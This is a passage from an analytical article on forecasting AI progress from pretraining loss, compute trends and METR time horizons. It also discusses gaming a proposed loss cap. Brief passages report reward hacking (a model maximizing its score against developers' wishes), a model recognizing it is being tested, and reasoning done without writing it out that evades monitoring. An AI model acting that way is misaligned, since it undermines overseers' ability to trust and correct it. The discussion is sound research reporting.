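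Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict every word of a text it has not seen, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low that floor is. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the loss that could still be removed. If the floor were 0.30, the same step would remove 13 percent, though the trend line would look the same.

Losses reported by different companies also can't be compared directly, because each company measures on its own data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra one of 0.761, but this gap doesn't show which model predicts text better. Even on the same text, loss depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model predicts. If two models both compress a passage to 3,000 bits, but one cuts it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses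 are 2.4 and 2.0 bits per token, although they predict the passage equally well. In a comparison of 19 models, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that differences between tokenizers could shift measured perplexity by up to 21.6 percent.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, and OpenAI staff replied to critics that this adjustment was easy, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The adjustment may also matter for OpenAI's own record, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

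A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 55 percent each time. It gets all ten right, and its average loss is 0.86 bits. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions and 40 percent on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.15 bits, because loss falls as a model gives the right answer more probability, even if the answer it picks stays the same. Loss and accuracy usually improve together over large amounts of varied text, but because they can diverge, loss cannot replace a test of the task itself.

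### What loss leaves out: GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it more widely is that it describes the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

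Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the comparison shows how much the choice of variable can matter. 机器之心 gives the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger base model, so it gives a rough idea of how much better pretraining alone raises scores. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which at that rate should have raised its score by less than one point. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI had used RL to train it to reason. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's version of the index. If Anthropic's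 scale is similar, a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed about 16 months of progress.

Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

For years, a chart of OpenAI's loss would have suggested near-stagnation, even as measured capability sped up. Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss trend then sped up roughly sevenfold from early 2026, but there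 was no comparable speed-up in the ECI.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress generally does not show up in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their base models in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a line to predict a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so lower loss did not account for about 52 percent of their progress.

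The interval on that share is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, and the result may not hold for the leading companies' closed models. Ivanov got much the same result with web text, which addresses one criticism of OpenAI's chart. Critics objected that measuring loss on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them on more code.

These results mean that a forecast based on loss needs a second variable whenever the later stages of training are changing. Pretraining still matters, because RL has to start from a base model and may produce better results with a better one.

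### What happens when the variable becomes a limit

Pachocki also proposes using loss, along with other measurements, to set "common limits" that all developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would give developers a reason to steer these measurements, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to steer it.

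OpenAI's loss record comes from years when the company wanted its loss to be as low as possible. Under a limit on how low loss could go, a developer would benefit from having a good model with a high loss. Kaplan lists several ways to get one, including changing how training winds down, adding training objectives alongside next-word prediction, or using different formats for the training text and the test text. These need not make the finished product worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

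An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or a switch to predicting several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim, by contrast, thinks a base model's loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though a company could still easily game it by sabotaging its own result on a particular dataset.

Kaplan argues that the ECI would hold up better as a limit, because customers pay for the abilities it measures. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests, and an auditor could catch the lie. The argument is sound for limits, but when the index is a target, a company that wants to look strong gains from training towards the tests in it, and gains more if buyers care more about those scores. The large number of tests makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

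Developers can also obey a limit and shift their effort to whatever it does not count. Kaplan expects that if pretraining were capped, companies would apply much more RL to smaller base models, perhaps even moving some next-word prediction into the RL stage. If Ivanov's figure applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and it would slow progress less if they moved staff and chips to RL.

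Kaplan also thinks the shift would be dangerous, since a single badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score at the expense of what its developers want. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

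Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better algorithms under a cap, even though they would not be allowed to use them in full. If a company then left the agreement, or developers agreed to relax the cap, loss could fall quickly to near its old trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one measure among several, because even a temporary delay gains time.

A binding limit on loss would make loss nearly useless to a forecaster, because it would stay just above the agreed level while the milestone being forecast might still arrive through RL. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce their "Superhuman AI Researcher". Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.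 A forecaster could sensibly do the same, using loss as a first sign of stronger base models and an output measure to check how capable those models turn out to be.

### Erdil's objection to extending present abilities

One objection specific to output measures is that anyone who starts from what AI can do today will underestimate what it does later, because most of its future value lies in tasks it cannot yet do (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*).

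His evidence is a series of forecasts that described future AI as a better version of the AI of the time. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well only where programmers could write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later in the decade, before models that write and draw appeared, other economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and could not do, and it did not mention programming, mathematics or reading comprehension.

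Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. It assumes that language models can affect 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23 percent of those would be cost-effective, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. A cost saving of about 15 percent on each of these tasks raises productivity on them by 17.6 percent, and 4.6 percent of 17.6 percent is roughly 0.8 percent. Erdil accepts this as a fair estimate for "LLMs, but better", but objects that it keeps the 20 percent fixed for a decade.

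For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which runs on roughly 10^15 operations a second and uses about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. AI developers can already match both amounts, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one takes between about 10^30 operations, an upper bound on what developers have already spent, and 10^45, an upper bound on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

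This method's weakness is that almost no evidence can correct it. If the upper bound were 10^40, the 20 percent would become 30 percent, and no measurement taken in the next few years would show which bound was right. Anyone can check a forecast from the ECI or time horizons within months.

Erdil's examples are also weaker evidence against those measures than against the forecasts he criticizes. Frey, Osborne and Acemoglu extrapolated from a description of which tasks AI could do, whereas a forecast based on the ECI extrapolates a level of difficulty, and the scale can include new kinds of task once someone writes a test for them. The ECI registered the gains from reasoning models even though no one had listed reasoning as a future ability. Epoch AI also checks the ECI against other output measures, and *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including time horizons and a combined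 mathematics index.

The objection still applies where models score close to zero. Erdil noted that there were no good benchmarks for remote office work or robotics in early 2025, and that models would have scored so close to zero on any such benchmark that a straight-line extrapolation might have put success decades or centuries away. The ECI has the same problem with its newest tests. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. An output trend is therefore a reasonable way to forecast when models will complete month-long software projects, since they already complete shorter ones, but a poor way to forecast when they will succeed at a kind of work that every model still fails.

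## Dating a milestone from growth in computing power

Long before AI had useful benchmarks, forecasters used the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computing power it would need, extended the trend in how much people could afford, and forecast its arrival for the year when the trend reached that amount. Forecasters still use this method, although training compute has become a weaker guide to which models are best.

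### From a budget to a date

The calculation starts by multiplying the cost of a training run by the number of operations a dollar buys, which gives the training compute. For 2023, Epoch AI assumed that the largest run cost $61 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. This total is then multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year to get effective compute.

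Because the three quantities are multiplied together, the growth rate in the formula for the crossing date is the sum of their yearly growth rates, each in orders of magnitude. If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year, spending doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year, or 0.92 orders of magnitude. A threshold of 10^31 is 5.6 orders of magnitude above the 2023 level, so the trend crosses it after about six years, in 2029. If algorithms stopped improving, reaching the threshold would take more than twelve years.

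The forecaster must also say which year's algorithms the threshold assumes. If 10^31 operations would be enough with 2023 algorithms, a developer in 2026 would need only a twenty-seventh as many, because algorithmic efficiency would have tripled three times.

Forecasters can look up past prices and spending, but algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The threshold, meaning how much computing human-level AI takes, is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it before someone builds such a system. The main forecasts differ mostly in how they estimate the threshold.

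### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power as his threshold. He estimated how much computing the retina does, because scientists understood it better than any other part of the brain, and scaled the result up to about 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, in about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the hardware arrived in 2008. Moravec had extended the trend for two decades and his hardware forecast was off by only two years, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

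His figure covers running a mind but not training one. Training for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, at that rate would take 10^22 operations in total. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about ten times as many operations to train and was still far from human level.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching the brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and that a $1,000 computer would provide this in 2023. At Epoch AI's prices for that year, $1,000 of hardware with a three-year life delivered only about 4 × 10^12 operations a second. Consumer chips doing low-precision arithmetic delivered more, but still fell well short of Kurzweil's figure. At the same prices, a company could have bought 2 × 10^16 operations a second for about $5 million. The date when a given amount of computing becomes affordable therefore depends heavily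 on how much the buyer can spend, and later forecasters treated spending as a separate variable.

Dan Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that he reviewed predictions by Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022 and found both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. Kurzweil's separate forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open.

### Cotra's biological anchors

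Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computing needed to train a mind as well as to run it. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train such a model, using this formula in slightly simplified form:

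training compute = F × H × n

F is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate of F was 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. The number of training examples, n, rises with the size of the model. H is the *effective horizon*, the amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H may be about one second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for a skill whose results take months to appear.

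If training takes 10^15 examples, the threshold is 10^31 operations with a horizon of one second and 10^37 with a horizon of 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Cotra thought every horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called the choice of horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She therefore combined six estimates, or anchors. Three use the formula, with a short, a medium and a long horizon. The genome anchor also uses it, but with a model that has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the number performed by the brains of all our ancestors since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

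The table gives the medians and weights from a summary by Epoch AI. The last two columns are a simple extrapolation from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020, at two rates of growth in effective compute.

| Anchor | Median threshold, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Crossed at 2.5-fold a year | Crossed at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
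| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2066 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The slower rate in the table follows from her long-run assumptions. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending to double every two years after 2025. Together, these produce about 2.5-fold growth a year. Her full model also included a rapid rise in spending before 2025 and limits on later growth, including a spending cap of 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. It gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030 and a 47 percent chance by 2050. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

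That date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she assumed about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's later data showed about 200 percent, a threefold gain. Real compute grew 3.6-fold a year, close to what she expected. Together with the algorithmic gains, that made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year.

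Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and later research found much faster gains on harder tasks. Even the unadjusted 16-month figure would have moved the medium-horizon crossing in the simple extrapolation from 2049 to about 2043.

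In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. She cited surprisingly fast progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and had a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

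Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar test in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. They kept Cotra's thresholds but took the growth rates from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. With these rates, the model gave only a 35 percent chance of reaching the milestone by 2070. Some of the tournament's inputs had proved wrong by 2023, even though they were made two years after Cotra's. With the thresholds unchanged, different growth rates had moved the forecast by decades in either direction.

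### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based their estimate on a test of imitation instead of on the brain. They assumed that a model can do a scientist's work if an expert cannot tell its scientific writing from the scientist's, even over a long text. They then used scaling laws to estimate the training compute at which a model should pass this test. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach.

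The scaling law comes from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. The amount by which L exceeds E measures how far the model's text departs from human text, and so how much evidence each token gives a judge.

Epoch AI's middle values give a rough threshold:

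1. The text must fool a human expert for about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of a typical scientific paper.
2. An ideal judge would need about 53 times less text than a human, so the model must fool the ideal judge for about 400 tokens.
3. To go from even odds to 90 percent certainty, the ideal judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2. Spread over 400 tokens, that is an excess loss of 0.0055 per token.
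4. By the scaling law, the cheapest model with so small an excess takes about 10^34 operations to train.

The last step makes the threshold extremely sensitive to the first two. With the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the required compute rises as roughly the 6.5th power of the required length, so text ten times as long raises the threshold by about six and a half orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for the length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, alone makes the threshold uncertain by 13 orders of magnitude. Both that range and the estimate of how much slower human judges are came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

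The calculation also extends the scaling law far beyond the models used to fit it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, notes that Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's published data and that correcting for them makes the forecast dates earlier.

Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, because an AI might do excellent science without writing like a human scientist. It therefore lowers the threshold from 10^34 operations to about 3 × 10^31, which is two-sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, to the 10^25 operations used in the largest training runs of 2023. It also adjusts for the fact that no run of up to 10^25 operations had produced transformative AI.

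The step from GPT-4o to o3 supports the upper-bound reading, because OpenAI made a model much more capable without making it much better at predicting human text.

When growth in spending, hardware and algorithms is included, Epoch AI's page gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084, with a median of 2029. The version that Convergence Analysis describes had a median of 2033. Epoch AI cautions that these figures come from extending trends and are not its authors' overall views. The median date has not yet arrived, so it is too early to score the forecast.

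### How growth changes the range of dates

Even a threshold uncertain by ten orders of magnitude or more can help date a milestone if compute grows fast enough. The range of dates, in years, is the range of thresholds, in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude compute grows each year.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Years to cross ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Doubling every 2.5 years, Cotra's rate for hardware prices | 83 |
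| 2.5-fold | Cotra's long-run rates for hardware, spending and algorithms | 26 |
| 7.8-fold | Total AI computing capacity, with threefold algorithmic gains | 11 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's figures for compute and algorithms since 2020 | 10 |
| 13.5-fold | Training compute growing 4.5-fold, with threefold algorithmic gains | 9 |

The current rate is probably within the last three rows. The 4.5-fold figure is within the four- to sixfold range that Sarma and colleagues collected for leading models since 2010. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in total computing capacity at only 2.6-fold in a year, slower than a few years ago. The largest training runs can grow faster than total capacity only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. Estimates of algorithmic gains are less certain than either figure. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the 13.5-fold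 rate would fall to ninefold, and crossing the ten orders of magnitude would take about ten and a half years instead of nine.

Faster growth in compute means that developers get through the possible values of the threshold sooner, but it doesn't show which value is correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of ten orders of magnitude. If compute doubles every 2.5 years, each year covers 0.12 orders of magnitude, so the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year is 1.2 percent. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the chance is about 10 percent, which gives the forecaster good reason to prepare sooner.

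The narrow range also requires fast growth to last until compute has crossed all of it. If real compute grew 3.6-fold a year for ten years, it would multiply by more than 300,000, and spending cannot keep contributing its share of that growth once a training run costs a noticeable part of the world's income. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for five years and then doubled every 2.5 years, it would cross the first five orders of magnitude in five years but take 42 years to cross the next five.

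Epoch AI's model includes such limits, capping the cost of a training run at a share of world output (with an 80 percent range from about 0.014 to 1.5 percent) and capping the total gain from algorithms. These caps help explain why its 10 percent date is only four years before the median, while its 90 percent date is 55 years after it. Fast growth in compute would reach a low threshold within a few years, but growth may slow long before compute reaches a high one.

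Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range further. Barnett's main criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that Cotra spread her threshold over more than 20 orders of magnitude but used a single value for each growth rate, which made her distribution of dates too narrow. Barnett was right about this, but also expected a corrected forecast to be later, because the price of computing had recently halved only about every 3.5 years. At that rate, hardware alone would take 116 years to cross ten orders of magnitude, not 83. The larger error turned out to be in the rate of algorithmic progress, and it made Cotra's forecast too late. If she had used a range for that rate, her model would have given more weight to both early and late dates.

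### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach mistaken, however carefully the forecaster handles uncertainty. In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on three factors:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms.
3. How much computing power it takes to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge.

Only the first can be graphed well, because knowledge has no natural unit and we know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge accumulates, the computing required should fall while the computing available rises, so the two will eventually meet. But a forecaster can't work out when from the trend in available computing alone.

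Yudkowsky argues that the number of operations the brain performs is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would date human-level AI to the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. He argues that they also use operations differently. Giving such estimates wide margins or averaging several of them does not help if none is relevant to the question.

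The comparison is a strong objection to Moravec's forecast, whose threshold was based entirely on the brain. It is a weaker objection to the Direct Approach, whose threshold comes from how the loss of real language models falls with compute. Its strength against Cotra's forecast is in between, because she based model size on the brain but the amount of training data on machine learning.

A more specific criticism is aimed at the assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. At that rate, they improved about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because the methods of 2006 could barely train a network with more than a few layers. A steady yearly rate of improvement doesn't account for new methods that make things possible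 that older methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing power.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a related problem raised by a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far AI falls short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they cannot be used to estimate how much computing power AI needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a five-year error in the date assigned to a threshold changes the threshold by a factor of 243.

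*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a broader version of the objection. It accepts that straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but, as with loss, nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to an ability that matters. The objection applies to any forecast from a few variables, but it is especially serious for compute because an operation count does not describe anything a model can do.

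### Replies to the objection

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way Cotra modelled, and that a lack of data, training environments or research ideas may hold them back as well as a lack of compute. He values the model as a rough upper bound, because once developers can afford an extremely wasteful method that would probably work, someone is likely to use that method or a cheaper one. On this basis, he put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

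This answers part of the objection, because an upper bound does not require knowing how developers will actually succeed. But the bound holds only if the wasteful method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a much larger version of GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, perhaps at about the level GPT-4 would reach. Later models went much further. Developers also added reasoning training, so this progress does not test the effect of size alone, but these models still build on the approach he expected to stall.

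However, an upper bound cannot show that an early date is unlikely. Karnofsky wrote that he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 percent. He had other reasons, such as the time needed to assemble training data, but the bounding argument does not support this view. Cotra, as quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, presented her output as a rough central estimate. Readers who took 2050 as the most likely date were using the model as she suggested, and it gave them a poor forecast.

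In the same reply, Karnofsky defends even Moravec, arguing that most people in 1988 thought human-level AI too remote to consider, and that Moravec will have been closer than they were if it arrives within a few decades of 2010. The comparison with people who dismissed the question is fair, but it would also favour many forecasts with worse reasoning that happened to name a date early in this century.

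The best evidence for using compute as the forecasting variable comes from AI progress since 2020. Astral Codex Ten argues that scaling laws have mostly held, that larger data centres have driven much of the progress, and that no new method has made the old measurements irrelevant. Reasoning models brought a visible change in 2024, but a small one on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra assumed that progress would be steady enough to measure in effective compute, and so far she has largely been right.

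Her forecast still went wrong on the factor that Yudkowsky had said was hard to graph, the growth of knowledge. He also predicted the direction of the error, arguing that researchers would find more efficient methods than any forecaster could foresee, so 2050 was too late. A graph of only hardware and spending leaves out algorithms, which account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, according to Epoch AI's figures. Kaplan puts their share of recent progress higher still.

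The corrected date of 2030 is only weak evidence for the method, because Crox obtained it in 2025 using growth rates that Cotra could not have known in 2020, and it matches what many forecasters had come to believe for other reasons. The match is also weak evidence for the threshold of 3 × 10^34 operations. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the simple extrapolation crosses that threshold in 2031, but it would cross one a thousand times lower in 2028 and one a thousand times higher in 2034. All three dates are close to current expectations, so the arrival of human-level AI in about 2030 would not show whether the anchors were right.

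### What compute trends can date

Compute trends are most reliable when the milestone is itself an amount of compute. Starting from a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 2023, a developer could reach 10^27 in about three years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, two years if it grew sixfold, and nearly four if it grew 2.6-fold. That two-year range is narrow enough for a regulator planning a law based on training compute, or an electricity company planning for new data centres.

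Even here, the trend only indicates when developers can afford to train a model of a given size. They may choose not to, as Anthropic's comparatively small training runs of 2026 illustrate. To predict when someone will actually train such a model, a forecaster also has to consider whether that is still the best way to spend the money.

To forecast when AI will gain a capability from growth in compute, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how much compute that capability requires, and some now base this estimate on measured performance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still extrapolates effective compute, but it uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This replaces a guess about the brain with data on what models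 have done at known levels of compute, but the forecaster must still decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

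## Dating a milestone from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasting from time horizons avoids the hardest part of forecasting from compute, which is estimating how many operations a capability takes. A time horizon is already an amount of work, so a forecaster who wants to date AI's first month-long software projects can start with a threshold of one month. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's series the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. How closely an hour on METR's scale matches an hour of someone's actual job depends on which tasks METR chose and whom it timed.

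### From timed tasks to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. METR scored all of them automatically.

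METR then timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours has a length of two hours. Failed attempts don't count, although nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

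Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted an attempt as a success if it met a standard based on human performance. For each model, METR then fitted a logistic curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the same function as in the ECI's equation. The fit estimates β and h. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. The table applies this rule to five of METR's tasks.

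| Task | Human time | Chance of success with a one-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a script that converts data, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 52% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 11% |

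In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, about seven months (95 percent interval 166 to 240 days). METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the steady exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, although they criticize other parts of the method.

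METR also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1, a later reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, so the ability to notice and correct mistakes matters more.

### A month-long project at the original pace

When METR published the trend in March 2025, the best model it had measured had a horizon of about one hour. To reach a work month, which is 167 hours, the horizon would have to double 7.4 times (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4). At seven months per doubling, that would take about 52 months, until July 2029.

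METR's own central estimate was also mid-2029. The same calculation gives July 2028 with a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the interval, and January 2030 with 240 days, the slow end. METR simulated several sources of error together, including the choice of tasks and noise in the human times, and got an 80 percent interval about two years wide. It warned that this 80 percent interval left out most of its uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the results would carry over to real work.

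METR chose a month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task could write large applications, found companies and make new scientific discoveries. METR added that new employees often become productive after about a month, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do. It counted only working hours because people can't work around the clock. Counting all 720 hours in a 30-day month would give a date about 15 months later.

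The original trend would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly two doublings more. A work month is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours, so the trend would reach it in June 2028 at the original pace, or in September 2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

### Where models did worse in November 2026

The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than the old ones, and it covers only tasks with answers METR can check. METR also tried more open-ended work that matters for automating AI research, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them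 useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Training methods are a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly, as it can with code or mathematical answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) had pointed out that METR could score all of its original tasks automatically, which means they were the kind of task this training suits best.

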